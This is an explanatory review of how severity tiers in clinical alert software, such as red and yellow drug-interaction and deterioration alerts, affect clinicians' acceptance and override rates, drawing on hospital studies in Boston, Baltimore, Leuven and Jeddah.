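# Severity tiers for AI warnings in clinical care: how traffic-light and red-flag designs affect whether clinicians respond

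## What severity tiers are and how a clinician's response is measured

An alert is any message from clinical software that warns of a possible problem with a patient or a decision, such as a new prescription that clashes with a drug the patient already takes or a blood pressure that has started to fall. Some alerts come from bedside monitors. Others come from the electronic health record, the software in which clinicians document visits and place orders. Because some alerts need more attention than others, designers often sort them into severity tiers, a small number of grades, each with its own appearance or required response. The familiar tiers are green, yellow and red. Hospitals have graded drug interaction alerts for years, and AI Consult, a tool built on a language model, now shows clinicians in a Kenyan clinic network a green, yellow or red signal during the visit.

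Severity tiers are meant to direct clinicians' attention to the cases that matter most. Whether clinicians respond as intended is hard to measure, because dismissing an alert is sometimes the right decision.

### One alert, from score to decision

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* describes a screen for intensive care units that shows many beds at once. For each bed, software analyses the patient's vital signs and scores the risk of cardiac arrest from 0 to 100, with a new score every 30 minutes. There are two alarm tiers. The border around the score turns yellow at 40 and red at 70.

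Suppose a patient's score rises from 35 to 74 in one update and the border turns red. A nurse may not notice the change. If she does, she can click on the score to see how it has moved, then go to the bed. If the patient is grey and short of breath, she may call a doctor. If the patient is sitting up and talking and a loose sensor explains the numbers, she may fix the sensor and carry on with her round. Both are responses to the red border, and both may be good care.

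Before the nurse was involved, the software estimated a risk, and a rule that people had chosen turned the estimate into a tier. This step loses information. Patients at 69 and 71 get different colours although the software rates them almost the same, while patients at 71 and 99 get the same colour. Designers can change the rule without changing the model, by moving the cutoff at 40 or 70.

### What a tier can stand for

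Red on this screen means that a cardiac arrest is more likely, not that it would be worse, since the software predicts only that one event. Red means something else in other systems, so it helps to distinguish how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how soon someone has to act.

How severe a harm is, how likely it is and how soon a clinician must act can vary independently. Two drugs taken together might cause a fatal heart rhythm, but only in very few patients. A new antibiotic might well cause a rash that is only unpleasant. An overdue cancer screening concerns a deadly disease but can still wait until next week.

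Designers of drug alerts have mostly graded them by how bad the harm would be. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* (Riedmann, Jung and colleagues, 2011) lists 20 factors that software could use to rank these alerts, drawn from 33 papers and five interviews with experts. The list separates the severity of an effect from its probability. Software might use severity to hide alerts about effects that cause little or no harm, and probability to warn about an anticoagulant only if the chance of internal bleeding is above 5%. Of the 133 passages the researchers found on ranking alerts, 18 concerned severity, more than any other factor, and 2 concerned probability.

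That imbalance probably has a practical cause. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, consulted a panel of software vendors, hospital specialists and regulators, who thought likelihood just as important as severity but harder to establish without knowing the patient. The companies that compile interaction lists don't know the patient, so they grade the drug pair in general. A "severe" drug alert may therefore be correct about the two drugs but have little relevance to the person about to take them.

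Urgency matters most where patients can worsen within minutes. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes AlertWatch AC, a hospital surveillance system. Its makers set each alert's priority by judging what could happen if nobody responds and how soon the harm could begin. Harm is "immediate" if it can develop before anyone would usually have time to correct the problem by hand, "prompt" if there is usually enough time to do so, and "delayed" if there is more time.

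A single colour can't show all three quantities separately. If the designers use it to mean that the possible outcome is severe, but the clinician takes it to mean that action is needed now, the clinician will repeatedly find that there was nothing to do.

### What changes from one tier to the next

The mildest differences between tiers are colour and position on the screen. A passive alert is visible, but the clinician does not have to respond to it. An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up, stops the clinician's work until it is answered. The clinician may also have to enter a reason before continuing. A hard stop, the strongest design, blocks the order altogether. Riedmann and colleagues sketch a system that uses this whole range, in which nobody can override alerts about life-threatening problems and minor alerts never interrupt.

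Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, describe a soft stop, which falls between a pop-up and a hard stop. It is a brief prompt for one more click or a short justification. They point out that hard stops often lead clinicians to unsafe workarounds, which is the main argument for soft stops.

Tiers can differ in other ways too. The top tier in AlertWatch AC can page a member of the care team. According to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, some bedside monitors let staff switch off all yellow alarms at once but not the red ones.

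None of these features is tied to a particular colour. For example, a red alert can appear unobtrusively in a corner, while a yellow one can block the whole screen. Many real systems change several features between tiers at once, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If clinicians respond more to a red pop-up than to a yellow line of text, the colour may have had no effect.

The colours have a history in equipment alarms. IEC 60601-1-8 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, such as ventilators and infusion pumps. IEC (2006), the second edition, defined alarm priorities by degree of urgency. IEC (2020), a later amendment, tied each priority to its effect on the clinician's work. A high-priority alarm requires an immediate response, so the clinician interrupts the current task. A medium-priority alarm requires a prompt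 response, so the clinician rearranges the current work. A low-priority alarm requires only awareness, and the clinician plans for later. The standard assigns flashing red indicator lights to high priority, flashing yellow to medium, and steady cyan or yellow to low. The clause on *Visual alarm signals* requires that a person with normal eyesight be able to make out the highest priority from 4 metres away. Manufacturers may add one, two or three exclamation marks, which also help anyone who has trouble telling the colours apart.

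Green marks information in this scheme, not an alarm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, gives the example of a green light on a running heating and cooling unit. A green tier in clinical software can imply more than that, because clinicians can easily read it as a judgement that the patient or the decision is fine.

The standard covers equipment, not drug alerts in electronic health records, so software designers can use its colours without following its definitions. The cardiac arrest screen takes its yellow and red from a different standard, the American human-factors standard ANSI/AAMI HE75. AlertWatch AC shows measurements in green, yellow and red, but its text alerts go from black to red to flashing red. Red therefore marks the worst range for a measurement but only the middle tier for an alert.

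Phansalkar and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature on drug interaction alerts and found no consensus on how many severity tiers there should be or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration used two, "critical" and "significant". First DataBank, a company that sells interaction lists, used three: "contraindicated", "severe" and "moderate". Other researchers had proposed five. Some vendors had clear definitions for their labels, but the clinicians who received the alerts could seldom see them.

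### Where to draw the line

Someone has to decide where each tier begins. For example, suppose software scores 1,000 hospital patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate.

The software's designers first try a low threshold. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%, and its specificity, the share of stable patients it does not flag, is 85%. The software therefore flags 16 of the 20 patients who deteriorate and 15% of the 980 who don't, or 147. Only 16 of the 163 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 10%.

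Adding a higher threshold for red, with 40% sensitivity and 98% specificity, catches 8 of the 20 true cases and wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 other patients. About 28 patients therefore get red alerts, and 8 of those alerts are correct. Patients who pass the low threshold but not the high one are yellow, and those who pass neither are green.

| Tier | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Share who deteriorate |
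|---|---|---|---|
| Red | about 28 | 8 | 29% |
| Yellow | about 135 | 8 | 6% |
| Green | 837 | 4 | 0.5% |

A patient in red is about 60 times as likely to deteriorate as one in green, but most patients in red do not deteriorate. Yellow contains as many deteriorating patients as red, among nearly five times as many people. A team that responds only to red will see 28 patients and miss 12 of the 20 who deteriorate. Responding to yellow as well reduces the number missed to 4 but adds 135 bedside visits.

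Over-flagging means giving alerts, or a high tier, to too many cases that don't need them. Under-flagging means giving no alert, or too low a tier, to a case that needs action. With a fixed model, moving a threshold to reduce one increases the other. If the designers lower the red threshold to the yellow one, red catches 16 patients instead of 8, but its positive predictive value falls from 29% to 10%. If they raise it, red becomes more believable, but more of the sick patients end up in yellow. A better model would reduce both errors.

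There are also more false alerts for each correct one in yellow (about 16) than in red (about 2.5). Whether 16 is too many depends on the burden of each check and the harm of missing a patient, and the software can't determine that.

With the same thresholds, red alerts are less often correct on a ward with healthier patients. If only 5 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software still produces about 22 red alerts, of which 2 are correct. The positive predictive value of red drops from 29% to 9%, even though the software is unchanged. A tier that clinicians trusted in intensive care may deserve much less trust on a general ward.

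Under the IEC's 2020 amendment, an alarm is "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that someone has to act within the time its priority implies. A high-priority alarm about a real problem that can wait for hours fails this test because its tier is wrong.

### Accepting and overriding

The most common measure of response is the acceptance rate, the share of alerts after which the clinician changes the decision as advised. For interruptive alerts, researchers often report the override rate instead, which is the share after which the clinician continues with the original decision. Passive alerts leave no record of an override, so researchers have to infer the response from what the clinician ordered next. A clinician who didn't follow the alert may have read it and disagreed, or never have seen it.

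A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of negligence, because the rate reflects the alerts at least as much as the clinicians who receive them. In the worked example, a clinician with perfect judgement would accept every correct alert and override every wrong one. If all 163 patients above the low threshold triggered a pop-up, this clinician would override 147 of the alerts, or 90%. If only red alerts triggered pop-ups, the same clinician would override about 71%.

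Override rates in practice are similar. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when clinicians order drugs. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses later judged from the patients' records whether the overrides were appropriate, and the average share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

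The second range is so wide that a single rate of appropriate overrides would mean little. Part of the spread comes from the type of alert. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts, from 27% to 87.5% for alerts about drug doses in patients with kidney problems, and from 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs. Some of the spread may also be due to each research team writing its own criteria. Assessors within a team agreed well with one another, but two teams might still have judged the same override differently.

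The reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts show why an override can be correct. The two most common were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Others were that no reasonable alternative existed, that the benefit outweighed the risk, or that the allergy entry in the record was wrong. A clinician who chooses "will monitor as recommended" and then orders the recommended blood test has done part of what the alert advised, but the software still logs an override.

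But some overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies examined injuries from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found that inappropriate overrides led to more of these injuries.

Acceptance needs the same scrutiny, because a clinician who accepts a false alert may withhold a drug that the patient needed, and the acceptance rate counts this the same as a prevented injury. Some studies also count responses that fall short of a changed decision. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of primary care clinicians in New York, counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, regardless of what the clinician then ordered.

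### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many alerts, most of them unhelpful. Clinicians may then dismiss the important alerts along with the rest. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable sensors, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. Staff in some hospitals had switched the alarms off.

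People use the term "alert fatigue" for at least two different processes, which Ancker and colleagues tried to tell apart. In overload, clinicians get too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless. In desensitization, a particular alert works well when it is new, but clinicians gradually stop noticing it. The remedy for overload is fewer useless alerts, while a new design might help with desensitization.

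The study covered 112 clinicians over three and a half years, with more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in this share. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

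They found no sign of desensitization. Acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months. But six is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite did find a decline. In that study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

These findings support overload more than desensitization, with some reservations. The researchers compared clinicians with one another rather than experimentally varying the number of reminders, so clinicians who received more may have differed in ways that the analysis didn't account for. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload. The researchers could learn little from responses to the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and that rate could hardly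 fall further.

Timing and relevance also matter. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and dismissing an alert because it was about something else. Others said that poor alerts didn't fatigue them because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that only asked staff whether they were tired of alerts could mistake this lack of fatigue for a sign that the alerts were working well.

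Automation bias, the opposite problem, is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take reassurance from the lack of a warning, despite other evidence. Cenacchi and colleagues built this bias into the simulated psychologists they used to test their diagnostic software, so their results can't show how strong it is in real psychologists. With severity tiers, the bias can work in either direction. A clinician may treat a patient because the screen is red, even though the examination is reassuring, or dismiss a worry about a patient because the screen is green.

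In the worked example, 4 of the 837 green patients deteriorate without triggering an alert. Dropping the yellow tier would spare staff 135 alerts but raise the number of such patients to 12. Fewer alerts may well be the right answer to fatigue, but they leave more patients whose safety depends on a clinician questioning a green rating.

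## Drug interaction alerts shown with and without tiers

The argument for severity tiers rests largely on drug interaction alerts, which are older and simpler than risk scores for cardiac arrest. When a clinician orders a drug, the software checks it against a list of interacting drug pairs and shows an alert if the patient already takes the other drug in a pair. The alert's tier comes from the same list, so the software makes no prediction about the patient.

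Two hospitals can use the same list of drug interactions but display its alerts differently, which lets researchers compare the displays. Two hospitals in Boston's Partners HealthCare network did this in the early 2000s. About ten years later, one of them replaced its software. The new tiers differed only in appearance, whereas the old ones had required different responses from clinicians.

### Two hospitals with the same list

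Brigham and Women's Hospital, part of Partners, introduced its drug interaction alerts in 1996. Every alert was a pop-up, however mild the interaction, and a clinician who rejected the advice had to type a reason. In 2001 Partners released a version with three tiers. Paterno (2006) describes how this version worked in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*.

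The top tier was for pairs of drugs that no patient should take together, such as sildenafil and the nitrates that heart patients take. These alerts were hard stops. The button for continuing the new order stayed inactive until the clinician agreed to stop the older drug; otherwise, the clinician had to drop the new order. Middle-tier alerts were pop-ups that clinicians could override only after picking a reason from a list or typing one. Lowest-tier alerts were lines of text on the prescribing screen that required no action.

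Over one year in 31 of the network's primary care practices, the software produced 73 alerts in the top tier, 3,770 in the middle tier and 12,760 in the lowest. Brigham's original design would have shown all 16,603 as pop-ups. The tiered design showed only the top two tiers as pop-ups, a total of 3,843, or 77% fewer.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared alert logs for adult inpatients at the network's two academic medical centres from February 2004 to February 2005. Brigham's wards still had the original design, without tiers, and logged 39,474 alerts. Massachusetts General Hospital had tiers and logged 31,876.

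Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without them. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%, respectively. For the middle tier, the rates were 29% and 10%, although *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 conference talk on the same comparison, lists the second rate as 11%.

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure clinicians' judgement, because the software gave them no way to refuse. The rate would have been the same if every alert had been wrong. Brigham's software presented all interactions in the same way, yet clinicians there accepted 34% of the most severe alerts, more than three times the rate for moderate ones. They could evidently recognise many of the serious interactions without a tier, perhaps from the text of the alert or from what they already knew about the drugs.

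### What the middle tier can show

The middle tier offers the better comparison because clinicians at both hospitals could override these alerts by giving a reason. The pop-up was much the same in both places, and the main difference was how many other pop-ups surrounded it. *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), another slide from the same conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the untiered hospital as treating every alert as if it belonged to the middle tier. The speaker attributed the higher acceptance at the tiered hospital to clinicians seeing fewer interruptive alerts and so having less alert fatigue.

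If that is right, tiers improved responses to middle-tier alerts mainly by reducing interruptions from mild ones. The result would then support interrupting clinicians less, but would provide little evidence about the effect of colours or labels.

The tiers may not explain the gap, because the two hospitals had separate ordering systems and different staff and patients. These or other differences could have contributed. The large number of alerts doesn't help much with this problem. A p-value below 0.001 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the comparison still included only one hospital with tiers and one without.

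The two hospitals may have differed in how clinicians answered the alert. Brigham's clinicians had to type their reasons. The tiered version for clinics had a list of reasons that included a promise to stop the drug the patient was already taking, and choosing it counted as acceptance. Clinicians in the primary care practices chose it 254 times. If Massachusetts General had the same list, some of its extra acceptances may have occurred because accepting was easier.

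Acceptance also varied widely where the tiers were the same. In the primary care practices, which shared the list and the three tiers, clinicians accepted 46% of middle-tier alerts in the same year. That is 17 percentage points more than at Massachusetts General, a difference almost as large as the 19-point gap between the two hospitals. Within the middle tier, Paterno found acceptance rates from 28% for tacrolimus with voriconazole to 91% for sumatriptan with zolmitriptan. Sumatriptan and zolmitriptan are migraine drugs of the same kind, so that alert was in effect about a duplicate prescription, which is easy to correct.

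Acceptance also varied after the tiers were in place. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary care clinicians in the network overrode 60.2% of middle-tier alerts between 2009 and 2011, so they accepted about 40%. In 2014–15, acceptance was 29% in Brigham's outpatient clinics. This may not be a true decline, because the two figures come from different groups of clinics and the list changed over the years. But neither 29% nor 46% should be treated as the rate that tiers produce.

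Brigham later adopted tiers on its wards too, and data from the hospital give the 2009 result some further support. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) studied three of its intensive care units in late 2011. Clinicians there overrode 72.9% of middle-tier alerts, so they accepted about 27%, against 10% on Brigham's wards before tiers. The comparison is rough, because the later figure covers only intensive care and comes more than six years after the earlier one. Still, the rise at Brigham is close to the gap between Brigham and Massachusetts General, which makes it less likely that the gap was due only to the hospitals having different doctors.

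### The move to Epic

On 31 May 2015 Brigham switched from its own electronic health record system to Epic, a commercial one. It also replaced its own list of drug interactions, which its pharmacists and physicians had trimmed over two decades, with a commercial list from First DataBank. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the last six months of the old outpatient system with the first six months of Epic, covering 3,277 clinicians.

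Both systems had three tiers. Wright and colleagues call the old system strongly tiered, meaning that the tier determines what the clinician has to do, and the new one weakly tiered, meaning that the tier changes only how the alert looks. Every interaction alert in Brigham's version of Epic was a pop-up that clinicians could override without giving a reason, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label.

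| Tier | Old system | Acceptance | Epic | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Red box, hard stop | 100% | Pop-up, reason optional | 8.4% |
| Middle | Yellow pop-up, reason required | 29.3% | Pop-up, reason optional | 7.5% |
| Lowest | Line of red text, no response possible | Not measured | Pop-up, reason optional | Not reported separately |

Overall acceptance of interruptive alerts fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Part of the drop came from the lowest-tier alerts, which had become interruptive. With those alerts excluded, acceptance still fell to 7.6%.

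The drop from 100% to 8.4% has the same flaw as the 100% in the earlier study, since it compares clinicians who had no choice with clinicians who did. Comparing the tiers within Epic is more useful. Clinicians accepted 8.4% of the alerts that the software marked as most severe and 7.5% of those it marked as moderate, so they responded almost identically to the two groups that the colours, icons and labels were meant to separate. At Brigham ten years earlier, when alerts had no tiers, the corresponding rates were 34% and 10%.

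A colour with no consequence attached seems to have had very little effect. The old system provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It used red for both the top tier and the text of the lowest tier, so clinicians could distinguish the two by the hard stop but not by red alone.

Neither study could show that colour has no effect. Nobody compared Epic's alerts with and without their colours. Clinicians might have accepted even fewer top-tier alerts if all the pop-ups had looked the same.

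### Which drugs were in each tier

Acceptance may also have been low because the tiers no longer held the same drug pairs. First DataBank's list is much longer than the one Brigham had built, and a longer list usually contains more interactions that a clinician can reasonably ignore. If the top tier contained many such pairs, clinicians would have been right to stop giving its alerts special attention.

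There is good evidence that this happened. In the intensive care units, Wong and colleagues found 73 overridden alerts from late 2015 that First DataBank classed as contraindicated. Only 12 would have been in the old system's top tier. The outpatient data also fit. Wright and colleagues list the drug pairs that had most often triggered a hard stop in the old system, and five of these were also in Epic's top tier. Clinicians accepted 28 of the 173 Epic alerts about those five pairs, or 16%. This was about twice the rate for Epic's top tier as a whole, so clinicians were still picking out some of the pairs that Brigham's own experts had considered most dangerous.

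But 16% is still low for combinations that an expert panel had said nobody should prescribe, and the contents of the tiers can't explain it. They can't explain the drop in acceptance in the middle tier either. Six common pairs were in the middle tier of both systems and caused pop-ups in both, yet acceptance fell for each pair, and from 27% to 8% for the six combined.

Even this comparison needs some care, because Epic produced far more alerts for some of the same pairs. Alerts about amlodipine with simvastatin rose from 608 to 2,391, and acceptance fell from 20.6% to 5.8%, but the number of accepted alerts rose slightly, from 125 to 139. Wright and colleagues couldn't explain the changes in the number of alerts per pair. Epic may have repeated the alert for patients who were already taking both drugs. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* notes that an alert seldom leads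 physicians to stop a drug the patient already takes, so such repeats would lower the acceptance rate even if clinicians were as careful as before.

This problem does not affect the two pairs that combine warfarin, an anticoagulant, with an antibiotic, because Epic produced fewer alerts about them than the old system had. Acceptance still fell from 31.7% to 17.9% for ciprofloxacin with warfarin, and from 26.8% to 9.9% for levofloxacin with warfarin. The drugs, the tier and the basic form of the alert were the same in both systems, so something else must have changed.

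### Fatigue, timing and effort

Alert fatigue is an obvious possible explanation, because interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. With other medication alerts included, such as those for allergies and doses, the total rose from about 9 to 36.

A change at Brigham provided a largely unplanned test of this explanation. In March 2016, the network's committee for such software stopped showing the lowest tier unless a clinician asked to see it, which cut interruptive interaction alerts by half. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle tier. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue was real but other differences between the systems mattered more.

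The conference speaker attributed the 19-point difference in the middle tier in the 2009 result to taking mild interactions out of the pop-ups. Brigham made the same change in Epic and the middle tier gained only 2.3 points, which casts doubt on that explanation.

The test was weaker than it looks, though, because halving the interaction alerts reduced all medication alerts only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, which removed about a quarter of the alerts that Epic had added. If the benefit grew in proportion, removing all of the added alerts would have recovered about 9 of the 22 points that the middle tier had lost. This is only a rough extrapolation, but fatigue may have mattered more than the 2.3 points suggest. Clinicians who have learned to distrust a system may also take a long time to trust it again after it improves.

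The old system also showed an alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug, while Epic showed all the alerts together when the clinician signed the finished orders. Clinicians could override the whole batch in Epic with a single click, but in the old system they had to respond to each drug pair separately.

Accepting an alert had become harder in Epic. Clinicians told Wong and colleagues that they sometimes had to re-enter all of their orders to change one drug. In the old system, overriding took more work than accepting because it required a reason. In Epic, overriding took one click, and a red icon probably didn't make up for the extra work of accepting.

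Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong tiering was probably the biggest single cause. They base this partly on an earlier study in which, by their account, acceptance rose from 34% to 100% in the top tier and from 10% to 29% in the middle tier after their outpatient system gained tiers. But Paterno and colleagues, who reported these figures, compared inpatients at two hospitals in the same year, not one system before and after a change, so the earlier result is weaker support than it appears. The move to Epic also changed the list, the number of alerts, their timing and the effort of answering them on the same day, so no analysis of the logs can fully separate the effects of these changes. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would take a randomized trial.

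My reading of the evidence would be unsafe if it

 rested on the size of any one drop, but the direction was the same in intensive care, where overrides of interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

### Whether to block the order

If tiers work by changing what clinicians have to do, the hard stop is the strongest tier. Brigham lost it when it moved to Epic, which at the time could not block an order over a drug interaction.

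Neither of the two main studies measured injuries, so it is hard to say how much patients were harmed. Wong and colleagues looked for injuries among overridden alerts for contraindicated drug pairs in intensive care. In 43 cases the patient had received both drugs, and a pharmacist who read the charts found no injury that the combination might have caused. This is only partly reassuring, because the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7%, and most of these alerts were about pairs that the old system had never blocked.

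A hard stop can also do harm. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports on a randomized trial, led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania, of a nearly hard-stop alert. The alert was very effective at changing what clinicians prescribed, but it delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately.

Even the 100% measures only what clinicians clicked. Paterno points out that a clinician could accept an alert and then order the second drug later in the same session, so the patient might still have taken both drugs.

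Partners dealt with the risk by keeping the top tier very small. Only 73 of the 16,603 alerts in its primary care practices were hard stops, and a committee decided which drug pairs to include. A hospital that applied hard stops to a commercial list without narrowing it this way would get a different result. If Brigham had blocked everything that First DataBank classed as contraindicated, it would have stopped 61 of the 73 orders that clinicians placed despite alerts in intensive care, even though its own experts had not put those pairs in the top tier.

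## When too many alerts are marked severe

Clinicians at Brigham paid little extra attention to the top tier of a commercial list, probably in part because that tier contained so many drug pairs. The same can happen wherever most alerts labelled severe need no action. Hospitals in Baltimore, Leuven, Jeddah and Seoul have each tried a different way to keep clinicians' attention on the serious alerts.

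### Deleting the middle tier

The 2009 comparison of two Boston hospitals suggested that clinicians pay more attention to serious alerts when mild ones stop interrupting them. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, switched off alerts for all drug interactions that First DataBank graded "intermediate". It kept alerts for "severe" interactions, which in its software included contraindicated drug pairs.

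Until then, Bayview's database had severity tiers, but its alerts did not immediately show them. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a single pop-up that listed all the interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions for a drug in the same font and colour. Clinicians had to click "Details" to learn how severe an interaction was.

The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after it. Each period had over 240,000 drug orders. The share of orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But because there were fewer alerts, the number of orders clinicians erased in response fell from about 3,300 to about 2,900.

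To see which alerts clinicians were accepting, the researchers looked separately at orders with only one alert.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate prescription | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after intermediate alerts were removed, but clinicians may not have paid more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9% without any change in behaviour. The researchers couldn't distinguish severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data, and they concede that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed.

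The other alerts are a better test of attention, because the hospital hadn't changed them. Clinicians accepted no more of the duplicate alerts than before, and slightly fewer of the allergy alerts. This is weak evidence against the idea that fewer interruptions make people more attentive, because clinicians still saw many unhelpful pop-ups. The software gave a duplicate alert even for drugs that clinicians commonly reorder more than once a day, and after the change duplicates made up 77% of the single alerts.

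### A top tier full of false alarms

Clinicians at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, could see the severity tiers. A group of the hospital's physicians and pharmacists had regraded the more serious drug interactions in a commercial database. A "very severe" alert stopped the order until the prescriber typed a reason and confirmed it with a password. A "severe" alert was a pop-up that the prescriber could dismiss without giving a reason, and the rest appeared passively in a ribbon on the screen.

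*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts between January 2019 and January 2021. These alerts all came from 64 drug combinations, and there was less than one per 100 prescriptions, so the tier was not especially broad. But two kinds of combination produced 82% of the alerts.

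The larger group, 49.8% of the total, concerned a newer anticoagulant tablet prescribed with another anticoagulant, usually injected heparin. Taking both can cause serious bleeding, but hospital patients often switch from one to the other, for example around an operation. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new prescription, so it gave an alert even if the patient had stopped one drug before starting the other. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of these alerts, and the reason they most often typed was "no concurrent therapy".

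Another 31.8% concerned pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on the electrocardiogram (ECG) that signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms when it is too long. The software didn't take the patient's QT interval into account, so it gave the same alert whether a recent ECG was normal or worrying.

Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and judged that 96.8% needed no further action. In the other 453 cases, they advised the physician to act, and physicians followed the advice 79.2% of the time. In 88 of the 8,159 anticoagulant overrides they reviewed, the patient did have prescriptions for both drugs at once, even though the prescriber had given the usual reason for overriding, "no concurrent therapy".

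Van De Sijpe and colleagues see this as a strong sign of alert fatigue. Some prescribers may have sincerely believed that a colleague had stopped the other drug. But they had little reason to check, because only about one in 93 of the anticoagulant overrides that pharmacists reviewed involved a real overlap.

Prescribers also overrode the more useful alerts about as often as the less useful ones. They overrode 88.9% of alerts about combining valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, with carbapenem antibiotics. Pharmacists reviewed 63 of these overrides and advised a change in 10 (16%), compared with about 1% for the anticoagulants. The numbers are small, but prescribers seem to have stopped distinguishing between alerts within the tier.

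Some of the overridden alerts may still have been useful, by prompting the prescriber to order an ECG or stop a drug later. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 patients in Geneva whose clinicians had overridden a high-risk QT alert. Within a week, 92% of the geriatric patients and 81% of the orthopaedic patients had an ECG. Clinicians changed the drugs for only three patients, all of whom turned out to have a dangerously long QT interval. It is unclear how many of the ECGs were due to the alerts, because only five records gave QT risk as the reason.

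### What a compulsory reason is worth

Prescribers in Leuven had to write their own reasons, while clinicians at King Abdulaziz Medical City in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, picked one from a drop-down list. The Jeddah software had four severity tiers, and only the top tier, shown in red, required a reason.

Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, reviewed 11,350 red alerts from the last four months of 2020. They don't give an overall figure for how many overrides were appropriate, and their partial figures are ambiguous. They report that residents (doctors in training) overrode 4,998 alerts appropriately, or 44%. That is 44% of all the red alerts in the study, but 81% of the 6,168 that residents received. For fellows, who are more senior, they give 37% without a count. If both percentages are shares of all the alerts,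 about four in five overrides were appropriate. If they are shares of each group's own alerts, only about two in five were.

The researchers give several reasons why so many red alerts were unhelpful. Dose alerts made up 41% of the total, but the software didn't account for facts that affect the right dose, such as the patient's weight and kidney function. Another 680 alerts warned about combining clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, with proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Evidence is mixed on whether that combination harms patients, and the risk may depend on which proton pump inhibitor they take. Some allergy alerts appeared because the software mistakenly treated the salt solution used to dilute one antibiotic as part of the drug that had caused the allergy.

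The override reasons were weak evidence. Every red alert offered the same list, so a clinician could answer a warning about a drug interaction with "allergy not proven". *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found similar problems at other sites. Some listed reasons had nothing to do with interactions. With many, the clinician committed to a later step, such as a blood test, but still had to remember to order it. With others, the clinician left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the reason.

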